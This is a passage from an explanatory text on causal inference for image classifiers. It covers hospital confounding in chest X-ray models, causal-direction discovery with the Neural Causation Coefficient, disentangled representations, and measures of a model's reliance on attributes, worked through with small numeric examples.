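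Part of their method uses front-door adjustment, which doesn't require a record of the confounder. It requires an intermediate variable M that carries the whole effect of X on Y and that the confounder affects only through X. *Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification* (2026) gives the formula for an image x and a diagnosis, with device settings and the operator's technique as unrecorded outside confounders:

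P(Y|do(x)) = Σ P(m|x) × [Σ P(Y|m,x′) × P(x′)]

The outer sum runs over values m of the intermediate variable, and the inner sum runs over all images x′. The first factor describes how the image affects M. The bracketed part describes how M affects the diagnosis, averaged over images to remove the confounder's influence.

A suitable M is hard to find. If a network computes m from the image by a fixed rule, each image has only one m, and the data don't contain most of the pairs of m and x′ that the formula requires. The thyroid paper says only that the principle inspired its method, which seems accurate. Also, if the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, P(Y|do(x)) equals P(Y) for every image, as with the melanoma photographs.

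### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Datasets often record which hospital an image came from, which makes hospitals easier to study than kitchens in this respect. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. The X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are the CXR-14 images from the chest-drain study.

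| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of the combined AUC came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had contributed no training images.

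Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. In every dataset, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
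| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network seemed to perform when tested on the same hospitals. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the sets were designed to differ only in where the pneumonia patients came from. The fall at Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% interval for the lowest figure, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps the interval for the balanced set, 0.645 to 0.819.

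The network did not need the hospital's name, which it was never given. When a hospital affects both the pixels and the probability of disease, the pixels contain evidence about the disease. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that show left and right were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. In NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each sufficient to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

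The same problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in portable X-rays from the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%), and a network correctly identified the department for every test image. The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. They noticed this only after checking images by hand.

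"Hospital confounding" in such data often combines several causal relationships. Patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department get a portable X-ray in bed, so severe pneumonia can cause the use of a portable scanner, which is reverse causation. The hospital can also affect the annotation. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore probably reflects labelling rather than how many patients had pneumonia.

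If the dataset records an outside variable, researchers can also train a network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and colleagues, 2020) does this for the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Technicians often choose the front-to-back direction for patients who can't stand, so the direction is a clue to how ill someone is. The resulting network did better than an ordinary one on images from other hospitals.

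### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They separated five variables about the patient, including age, sex and whether the patient had recently fallen, from 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority.

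The network predicted all 19 variables from the pixels better than chance. It identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only process variables, and no image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

The researchers then tested the same fracture network on smaller sets of images. Each set included all the fractures from the test data and a different selection of patients without fractures.

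| How they chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar in age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar in all patient and process variables | 0.52 |

Most of the patient variables are causes of the fracture or confounders inside the scene, while most of the process variables are outside it. When patients were matched on both sets of variables, the network performed at about chance level (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching can make a test harder because it compares patients whom doctors found equally worrying. But it doesn't remove the fracture from the image, so a network that recognised the fracture should still have scored well.

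Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another hip-fracture network, built by William Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched sets. This test was less demanding because it had fewer recorded variables to match, but it suggests that networks don't have to depend on confounders even when those confounders are available.

A doctor using the first network could easily count the same evidence twice. If she knows that a patient fell, she already suspects a fracture, and the network's high score may partly reflect the same fall.

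### Hospitals in tissue images

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres, and the task is to find tumour tissue. The centres prepare and stain tissue differently and don't all use the same scanner.

Many researchers now start such tasks from a foundation model, a network trained on a huge collection of tissue images, which turns each new image into a list of numbers called features. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, grouped the features that one such model, Phikon-v2, produced for images from these centres. The groups' agreement was 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with the presence of tumour, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Features from the three centres that shared a scanner model formed a single cloud, and those from the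 other two, each with its own scanner, formed separate ones. This suggests that the scanner affects the features more than anything else about the hospital does.

Other models share this problem, though Phikon-v2 is one of the weaker ones on this measure. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one of those models. Cancer classifiers built on the features also systematically confused images with those of other classes from the same centre. These errors are more worrying than the accuracy figures, because a model could represent the centre without its predictions depending on it.

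The same work introduced a "robustness index". *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) gives its formula. For each image, one finds the images with the most similar features (the top 25, for example) and counts how many share its biological class and how many share its centre. The index is the total number of same-class matches divided by the total number of same-centre matches. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, and only slightly.

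The threshold of 1 has no fixed meaning, though. With two equally common classes and five equally common centres, features assigned at random would score about 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Comparing models on the same dataset is safer than drawing strong conclusions from a single value.

Later studies use a revised index from the PathoROB benchmark, on which higher is better and 1 is the goal. Filiot and colleagues trained ten foundation models further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains, and their average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's features then grouped by tumour (0.67) and hardly at all by centre (0.01), although the extra training used no images from the five centres. Scores on other medical tasks mostly improved too, so the models apparently didn't need the scanner information to do well.

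The centre effect persists in current models, according to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), whose own measure ranked 20 of them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) improved every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366 on the PathoROB index, but the scores tended to level off at about 0.9.

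## What images alone reveal about causal structure

The table of 1,000 greenhouse photographs fits A→Y, Y→A and A←C→Y equally well, and more photographs from the same greenhouse would not change this. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) defines a causal model as identifiable if no model with a different causal graph could produce the same distribution of data. By this definition, the causal model behind the greenhouse photographs is not identifiable from the photographs alone.

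Without further assumptions, the joint distribution of two correlated variables X and Y does not identify the causal model that produced it. Drawing X first and then Y from P(Y|X) gives the same distribution as drawing Y first and then X from P(X|Y), and either order could match the real causal process. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how causes produce effects. If the data fit that assumption in only one direction, that is the causal direction, provided the assumption is true.

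### How additive noise breaks the tie

A common assumption is that an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, or Y = f(X) + E. Suppose each plant is equally likely to have one, two or three colonies of aphids. Each colony makes one leaf droop, and with probability 1/2 one more leaf droops for an unrelated reason. If X is the number of colonies and Y is the number of drooping leaves, then Y = X + E, where E is 0 or 1.

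| | 1 colony | 2 colonies | 3 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drooping leaf | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 drooping leaves | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 drooping leaves | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 drooping leaves | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

When the number of drooping leaves (Y) is written as a function of the number of colonies (X) plus noise, the noise is the same fair coin flip for every number of colonies. When the number of colonies is instead written as a function of the number of drooping leaves plus noise, the noise depends on Y, whatever function one chooses. It has to be constant for plants with one drooping leaf, which always have exactly one colony, but it has to vary for plants with two drooping leaves, which can have one or two colonies. The assumption that the noise is independent of the input therefore holds only for X→Y.

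The table itself doesn't rule out Y→X. Perhaps the drooping comes first, and a plant with one drooping leaf always attracts one colony, while a plant with two attracts one or two colonies. That would produce the same six combinations, but not by an additive-noise mechanism.

Sometimes the assumption fits both directions. This happens if f is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow a bell curve. It also happens in the original greenhouse table, if "adding noise" to a yes-or-no variable means flipping it at random. Whichever of wilting and aphids is treated as the cause, the other matches it except in a random 18% of plants.

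*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* describes another clue, which works when there is no noise. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X². Half of the Y values are then below 0.25, because the curve is nearly flat near X = 0. If Y were the cause, its values would be concentrated where the curve from Y to X is steepest. That would be an odd coincidence if causes and mechanisms are independent, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume.

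A method built on the wrong assumption can do much worse than guessing. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports that RESIT, a method that looks for independent additive noise, got the causal direction right for all 100 simulated pairs in which the noise was additive. In two other sets of 100, where the size of the noise depends on the cause, it was right for 3 pairs in one set and 5 in the other.

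### A network that guesses causal direction

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, by David Lopez-Paz and colleagues, replaces hand-picked clues with a neural network that learns them from examples. The network, called the Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC), takes in a scatterplot of two variables and outputs which one is the cause:

NCC = ψ(average of φ(x, y) over all points)

Here φ is a small network that turns each point into a list of numbers, and ψ is another that turns the average of those lists into a prediction. Because of the averaging, the order of the points doesn't matter and their number can vary.

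Real scatterplots with a known causal direction are scarce, so the researchers simulated them. For each one, a program:

1. drew values of the cause from a random mixture of one to five bell curves;
2. drew a random smooth curve to serve as the mechanism;
3. added noise to the effect, with the amount of noise varying along the curve.

Each scatterplot appeared twice in training, once with the axes swapped and the answer reversed, so the network couldn't do well by always favouring one axis.

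NCC got 79% right on the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of 100 real datasets with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature. The best earlier method got 75%. NCC's result is clearly better than guessing, and impressive for a network that had never seen real data. But with 100 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so its lead over the earlier method could easily be due to chance.

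Networks trained on simulations still depend on assumptions. Montagna and colleagues studied CSIvA, a newer network that also learns causal direction from simulated data. It did well on new datasets of the same kind as its training data but failed on kinds of mechanism or noise it hadn't been trained on. Training it on several kinds together helped. So NCC depends roughly on the assumption that real causes and effects look like the simulated ones in its training data.

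Other methods have scored both lower and higher than NCC on the Tübingen pairs:

- *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), which introduced the benchmark, reports 63% for the original additive-noise method, give or take 10 points.
- *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) found that its statistical test couldn't settle the direction for more than 60 of 98 pairs. When forced to choose, two versions of the method got 54% and 66%.
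- *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* (2026) cites accuracies of 81.6% and 82.0% for two other methods.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because researchers use different subsets of the pairs and different rules for close calls. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran several methods (though not NCC) without tuning them and required an answer for every pair. One of them, SLOPE, got 77.2%. Its published accuracy of 82.4% left out the pairs for which it gave no answer. A crude alternative got 74.7% by sorting one variable by the other and measuring how well a standard file-compression program shrank the result.

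Stienstra also simulated 500 pairs in which a hidden common cause produced the whole correlation. Both methods still output a causal direction for these pairs, because they had no other possible output. A user could have noticed the problem from the compression method's scores, which were much closer to zero for these pairs than for pairs in which one variable caused the other, but not from SLOPE's confidence.

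These methods also have trouble with categorical data, which includes most labels and attributes in image datasets. On simulated categorical data, the compression method was always right when several causes led to the same certain effect, and always wrong when one cause led at random to several effects. SLOPE was always wrong in the first case and always right in the second. Stienstra concludes that the compression score detects which variable is easier to predict from the other, not which is the cause.

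### Bridges, cars and dispositions

To apply NCC to photographs, one has to decide what it means for one kind of object to cause another. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* starts from a picture of a car crossing a bridge. If someone removed the car, the river and the bridge could stay as they are, but removing the bridge would leave the car hanging in the air, so the car would have to go too. In this scene, the bridge causes the presence of the car.

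In another photograph the car may be driving under the bridge, and removing the bridge would leave the car in place. The paper therefore defines causation between categories by counting images. Let C(A,B) be the number of images in which the B objects would disappear if one removed the A objects. Category A causes category B if C(A,B) is sufficiently larger than C(B,A). If the car is on the bridge in 70 of 100 photographs that show both, then C(bridge, car) is 70 and C(car, bridge) is 0.

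The paper calls these tendencies "causal dispositions", after a philosophical theory in which causation comes from the powers of objects, such as a bridge's power to hold up a car. Nobody has a dataset with such counts, though, so the researchers couldn't check NCC against them directly. They used an indirect test, based on two ways of sorting the features that a vision network detects:

- An object feature responds mostly to what is inside the box drawn around an object, and a context feature mostly to what is outside it.
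- A causal feature stands for something that causes the object's presence, and an anticausal feature for something the object causes.

They predicted that anticausal features tend to be object features, because many effects of an object are its own parts. For example, the presence of a car causes wheels to be present, and the wheels are inside the car's bounding box. They expected little or no such pattern for context, which can contain both causes, such as the asphalt under a car, and effects, such as its shadow.

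### Twenty classes of object

The experiment used 99,309 photographs from MS-COCO, each with at least one object from 20 classes, including cars, dogs, chairs and people. It went like this:

1. A network trained on ImageNet gave each photograph a score on 512 features.
2. A further network, trained on another set of photographs, used those features to score the photograph for each of the 20 classes.
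3. For every combination of class and feature, the researchers made a scatterplot with one point per photograph and gave it to NCC. That makes 10,240 scatterplots.
4. For each class, they kept the 1% of features that NCC rated most causal and the 1% it rated most anticausal, or about five of each.
5. They blacked out the object's box in every photograph and measured how much each feature's score changed relative to its usual size. A large change means that the feature depends on the object. They then did the same with everything outside the box.

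Using scores avoided the problem with categories, because NCC had trained on continuous values. This version had also trained on shuffled scatterplots so that it could recognise unrelated variables.

In all 20 classes, the top anticausal features depended more on the object, on average, than the top causal features did. With the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%, this held in 16 classes. Context showed no consistent pattern. The difference for objects disappeared when the features were ranked by their correlation with the class, so NCC was picking up something other than the strength of the correlation.

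They conclude that image datasets contain a signal about the causal dispositions of objects, and put the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

### What else could explain the result

That probability treats the 20 classes as independent coin tosses, but they all used the same 512 features, the same networks and many of the same photographs. Cats, dogs, horses, sheep and cows probably also share features such as fur and legs. If the 20 classes were equivalent to five independent groups, the probability of 20 out of 20 would be 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. The result for the top 20% of features is weaker, because even with independent classes, at least 16 out of 20 would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time.

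A bigger problem is that NCC was applied to scores from networks, not to the actual presence of wheels or cars. The paper argues that the scores are highly correlated with the objects and features they represent, so an apparent causal direction between scores suggests the same direction in the world. But the class scores were computed from the feature scores, so in all 10,240 scatterplots, changing a feature score can change the class score and never the reverse. An anticausal label from NCC is therefore wrong about the scores, and may or may not be right about the scene.

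NCC might be responding to something other than causation. A feature that detects fur may have low scores in photographs without a dog and widely varying scores in photographs with one, while a feature that detects grass varies in both. If NCC classifies the first pattern as an effect, it will pick out object features whether or not the object caused anything. The experiment can't rule this out, because there was no independent evidence of which features were causal. The researchers assumed that anticausal features are mostly parts of objects, then took the link with object features as evidence that NCC had found the anticausal ones.

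The paper acknowledges that it had no control over confounding or selection. NCC could output only "cause", "effect" or "unrelated", none of which is correct for two things that share a common cause. The choice of photographs also introduced some selection. Each photograph contains at least one of the 20 classes, so one without a dog is more likely to contain a cat, just as keeping only images with A or Y made A and Y negatively correlated in the example.

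The researchers also ran NCC on pairs of object classes, which is closer to the original question about bridges and cars. Among the strongest results were "dining table causes bottle" and "television causes chair". The first passes the removal test, because a bottle standing on a table would fall if the table were removed. The second fails, because removing a television would leave the chairs where they were. The correlation between televisions and chairs seems much better explained by living rooms that contain both.

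There seems to be no published replication of the image experiment. In *From Dependence to Causation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, Lopez-Paz (2016) says that causal inference algorithms in general rely on assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. So although the 20 out of 20 result is a real pattern that needs explaining, it's weak evidence that anyone can infer causal direction from a collection of photographs. A better test would use scenes whose causal direction is already known, for example because someone arranged them.

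### Why models merge correlated factors

NCC starts from features that a network has already learned. In another approach, researchers try to learn the latent factors themselves, such as an object's size and colour, and give each its own coordinate in the model. They call such a representation disentangled and usually learn it with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Most versions assume that these numbers vary independently.

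Images alone may not be enough to identify the true factors, even when those factors are independent. If two independent factors each follow a standard normal distribution, their sum and difference are also independent and normally distributed, so a model can describe the same images with either pair. Picking out the factors that people care about requires extra information.

When the factors are correlated, the standard assumption that they are independent favours a model whose coordinates mix them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of height and foot length. A model with a separate, independent coordinate for each would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. Suppose both quantities have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Their sum then has a variance of 3.6, their difference has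 a variance of 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated. The model can therefore use "overall size" and "height relative to feet" as independent coordinates, and it fits the data better with these than with height and foot length.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the true factors are correlated and the model's coordinates are independent, the model can match the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. This holds whether height affects foot length or age affects both.

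Researchers trained 4,260 models to test how much correlation between factors matters in practice. In one set of simulated images, they made object size correlate with viewing angle and measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the model.

| Correlation between size and angle | Entanglement of size and angle | Typical entanglement of other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
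| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller on two other datasets (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16, with strong correlation). The models also generalized surprisingly well to new combinations of values. One that had merged size and angle could still reconstruct images with size-angle pairs that were not in its training data.

A little extra information helped a lot. A simple correction using the true size and angle of just 100 images reduced the entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked even better, often giving perfect scores on a standard measure of disentanglement, even though the model wasn't told which factor had changed and the pairs still followed the correlation. Consecutive video frames could supply similar pairs if only one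 factor changes at a time.

### Adding a labelled confounder

Liu, Yuan and colleagues, in *C-Disentanglement*, instead use labels for a confounder as the extra information. In a collection of fruit photographs, colour and shape are correlated because the type of fruit affects both, but among apples alone they may vary independently. So the method requires coordinates to be independent within each value of the confounder, but not across the whole dataset.

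The method recovered the true factors of simulated 3D shapes better than earlier methods did, scoring 31.9 on a measure of how closely the recovered factors matched the true ones, compared with 26.8 for the best alternative. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on images where red objects tended to be cubes and tested them on images without that correlation. A standard model that also received the label did worse, so the label alone doesn't explain the gains.

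The case is weaker on real photographs. For CelebA, the "confounder" was whether the person wears eyeglasses. Glasses don't cause grey hair or wrinkles. Age more likely causes all three, so glasses are an effect of the real confounder, and holding them fixed removes only part of the correlation, as with the sinks that stood in for kitchens. The method still reconstructed CelebA portraits more accurately than the others (an error of 0.18 against 0.25 for the next best), but nobody knows the true factors behind those portraits, so this can't show that the method found them.

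Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must choose the confounder, which must have a limited number of distinct values. Their method also assumes that none of the factors causes another, so it can separate colour from shape but couldn't detect that one affects the other.

### When an attribute's effect on the label can be identified

Often the question is only whether a particular attribute affects a particular label, and by how much. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) give two situations in which the data are enough to answer it.

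In the first, the label depends only on the image, as when annotators see nothing else. One also needs to know how images change when someone sets the attribute, for example by editing it. The effect then follows from a sum over all images x:

P(Y|do(a)) = Σ P(Y|x) × P(x|do(a))

In the hand and ladle example, suppose that the label depends only on how large the spoon looks. Annotators write "ladle" for 80% of spoons that look large and 20% of those that look small. After an editor adds a hand, 30% of the spoons look large, compared with 10% without one. The probability of "ladle" is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 with a hand and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 without, so the hand raises it by 12 percentage points. A hidden common cause of hands and ladles wouldn't affect this calculation. However, the result describes only the effect on the annotation, and its accuracy depends on the quality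 of the edits, because P(Y|x) is a guess for edited pictures that look like nothing in the dataset.

In the second situation, nobody edits anything, but the dataset records every attribute that affects the label. Adjusting for those attributes is then enough. If an unrecorded factor affects both the attribute and the label, neither result applies.

Even an identifiable effect can be hard to estimate. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets with an attribute whose true effect was zero. Two contained artificial sentences, and the third contained handwritten digits, some of them rotated. They varied how often the attribute followed its correlation, from half the time (no correlation) to 99%. These are the estimates from one of their two methods:

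| Dataset | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rotated digits | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Sentences, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

At 99%, only one example in 100 breaks the pattern, which leaves very little evidence to distinguish the attribute from the real cause. More data should help in the first two rows but not in the last, where the effect isn't identifiable.

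Kumar and colleagues use the estimates to train classifiers and show that, in a simple model, ranking the attributes roughly correctly is enough. They give no guarantee for data in which the condition the label records causes the image, as is the case for biopsies and most other disease labels.

### A second greenhouse

Data from a second place can distinguish between causal graphs that fit the first place's data equally well, which more data from the first place can't do. Under Y→A, the better-watered greenhouse, where only 10% of the plants wilt, is one such place. For the other graphs, we likewise assume that only the first cause is rarer in the second place, so 10% of the plants have aphids under A→Y, and 10% stand on a hot bench under A←C→Y.

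| | Share of plants with aphids that wilt | Share of wilting plants with aphids |
|---|---|---|
| First greenhouse, any graph | 82% | 82% |
| Second greenhouse, A→Y | 82% | 34% |
| Second greenhouse, Y→A | 34% | 82% |
| Second greenhouse, A←C→Y | 50% | 50% |

The three graphs now predict different data, which is the main reason to collect images from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years. This approach works only if the mechanisms stay the same across environments, and hospitals rarely differ in just one respect. If the second greenhouse also has a hardier variety of plant, the figures could take almost any value.

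It also works only if someone recorded which greenhouse each photograph came from. Pooling the photographs gives a single table again and brings back the tie. Other records can help in the same way, by supplying information that, like the greenhouse, isn't reliably in the pixels. Dates can show that a pneumothorax came before the chest drain, and a note on how doctors made the diagnosis can show whether the image could have influenced the label.

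Interventions are better still, because the experimenter knows what changed, and they can also help a classifier directly. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) simulated data in which one factor causes another, then mixed in examples where they had set the second factor independently. On easy tasks, the network learned the right rule even when only 1% of the data came from these interventions, provided those examples were sampled often during training. On harder tasks, the network relied less on the wrong factor as it was trained on more of them.

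### Causal representation learning in a light tunnel

Causal representation learning tries to recover both the latent factors behind images and the causal relations between them. Its methods come with proofs of identifiability, which typically require extra information of the kinds above. Researchers mostly test the methods on simulated images that satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of these methods on a real device, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers (filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them). Five settings determine the picture: the brightness of red, green and blue, and the two polariser angles. The researchers chose the settings themselves, so they knew the true values. An ordinary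 network trained with those values could predict all five settings from the pictures, which shows that the pictures contained enough information to recover them.

- **Contrastive learning** compares ordinary images with images taken after an intervention on each factor. It received 60,000 images. Its match with the true factors was 0.285, where 1 would be perfect, and it drew very different causal graphs each time it ran. On images from a simulator of the same tunnel, the match was 0.891.
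- **Multiview learning** looks for factors that different measurements of the same scene have in common. It recovered the colours from the pictures and the light sensors, but not the angles, even when one of the measurements was almost a direct reading of the angle.
- **CITRIS** uses sequences of images and a record of which factor someone changed at each step. It failed on the real images (0.092, where 1 is ideal) and on the simulated ones (0.120).

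The contrastive method probably failed because of noise. It assumes that the same settings always give the same picture, but the lamp flickers and the camera's sensor is imperfect. The other two methods did about as badly without any noise, so Gamella and colleagues suspect that training problems played a part.

The test was fairly favorable to the methods, because a computer set the causal relationships between the five settings to suit each one. Only the step from settings to pixels was not designed to fit. A chest X-ray has far more factors, and nobody can list them all. Still, the test covered only three methods and one device, and better training might make some of the methods work.

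*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames of scenes such as traffic and robot arms. The scenes are computer-generated, so the true factors and the causal links between them are all known, but success on them wouldn't show that a method works on real camera images.

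## Measuring whether a model relies on an attribute

Photographs alone rarely show whether aphids cause wilting. Testing whether aphids in a photograph raise a classifier's output is much easier, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on the photograph, change the photograph and run it again.

In a classifier, causation runs from the pixels to the output, whichever way it runs between the attribute and the label in the world. A chest drain results from a pneumothorax, but in an X-ray it can cause a high pneumothorax score. The output can't change the picture, so reverse causation is impossible. An attribute can still correlate with the output without affecting it, for example because it tends to appear alongside something that does.

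An attribute's correlation with the label is a property of the dataset, while its correlation with the model's output depends on both the dataset and the model. Neither correlation measures the model's reliance on the attribute, which is the attribute's effect on the output.

### A hair-colour model that seems to use makeup

Suppose 500 of 1,000 portraits show makeup. Blond hair appears in 200 of those 500 (40%) and in 50 of the 500 without makeup (10%). A "hair-only" model outputs 0.8 for "blond" when the hair looks blond and 0.3 when it doesn't, and ignores everything else. A "mixed" model does the same but subtracts 0.15 if it detects makeup.

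| | Portraits | Hair-only model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup, blond | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Makeup, not blond | 300 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| No makeup, blond | 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No makeup, not blond | 450 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average with makeup | 500 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average without makeup | 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Comparing a model's average scores for portraits with and without makeup can be misleading about whether the model uses makeup. The hair-only model averages 0.50 on portraits with makeup and 0.35 on those without, but removing the makeup in an image editor wouldn't change any of its outputs. The mixed model's averages are equal, yet adding makeup to any portrait lowers its output by 0.15.

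Comparing only portraits with the same hair colour gives the right answer for both models. This is the adjustment formula again, and it works because hair colour is the only other thing either model uses. Nobody has a complete list of what a real network uses, so adjusting for known attributes could still give the wrong answer.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define reliance as an average over images. Their word for an attribute is "concept". For a concept C and a model that outputs f(I) for an image I, the causal concept effect is:

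CaCE = E[f(I)|do(C=1)] − E[f(I)|do(C=0)]

E means the average. The first term is the average output when someone puts the concept into every image, and the second is the average output when someone removes it from every image. Without the two do-operators, the formula gives the plain difference in average output between images that happen to have the concept and images that don't. For makeup, the hair-only model has a plain difference of 0.15 and a causal concept effect of 0, while the mixed model has a plain difference of 0 and a causal concept effect of −0.15.

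Effects on individual images can also cancel out in an average. If makeup raised the output by 0.2 in half of the portraits and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, the causal concept effect would be zero, even though the model relied on makeup in every portrait.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on images of a single bar. The label is whether the bar is horizontal or vertical, and the concept is whether it is red or green. Because a program draws the images, they could redraw each bar in the other colour and measure the true effect of colour exactly.

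| Share of horizontal bars that are red | Share of vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour, so the plain difference of 0.21 comes from the correlation between colour and orientation in the dataset. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars are horizontal and only 40% of the green ones are, so any classifier that gets every orientation right will show a plain difference of about 0.2.

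TCAV is an explanation method that finds a direction in the network's internal values meant to represent the concept. Its score is the share of images in which a small step in that direction raises the class score. This share isn't an effect size, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the 0.76 that colour mattered.

A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the attribute either. In another run, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and with enough training data the network still learned to ignore colour.

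No program can redraw a real photograph so exactly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to generate images from a class, a concept and a code for everything else. This let them switch the concept and keep the rest the same. In the last row of the table, where the true effect is 0.58, generating both images of each pair from scratch gave an estimate of 0.59. Starting from an existing image and generating only its counterpart gave 0.30.

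They also trained a classifier to tell women from men on CelebA portraits in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blond hair. The plain difference for blond hair was 0.75, and their two estimates of its effect were 0.59 and 0.51. An estimate made with a separate image generator was 0.52. This agreement is encouraging, but the true effect is unknown, and two generators can produce the same error.

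They suggest checking that the estimated effect of the label itself is large and that the estimated effect of a random, meaningless concept is close to zero (theirs was 0.003). If either check fails, the estimates are probably wrong, but passing both doesn't show that they are right.

Methods that don't change the input have done poorly on text as well. *CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of texts that let researchers measure a concept's actual effect on a language model's predictions. Most of the leading explanation methods it tested, including TCAV, predicted that effect no better than a simple baseline.

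### Finding influences without editing

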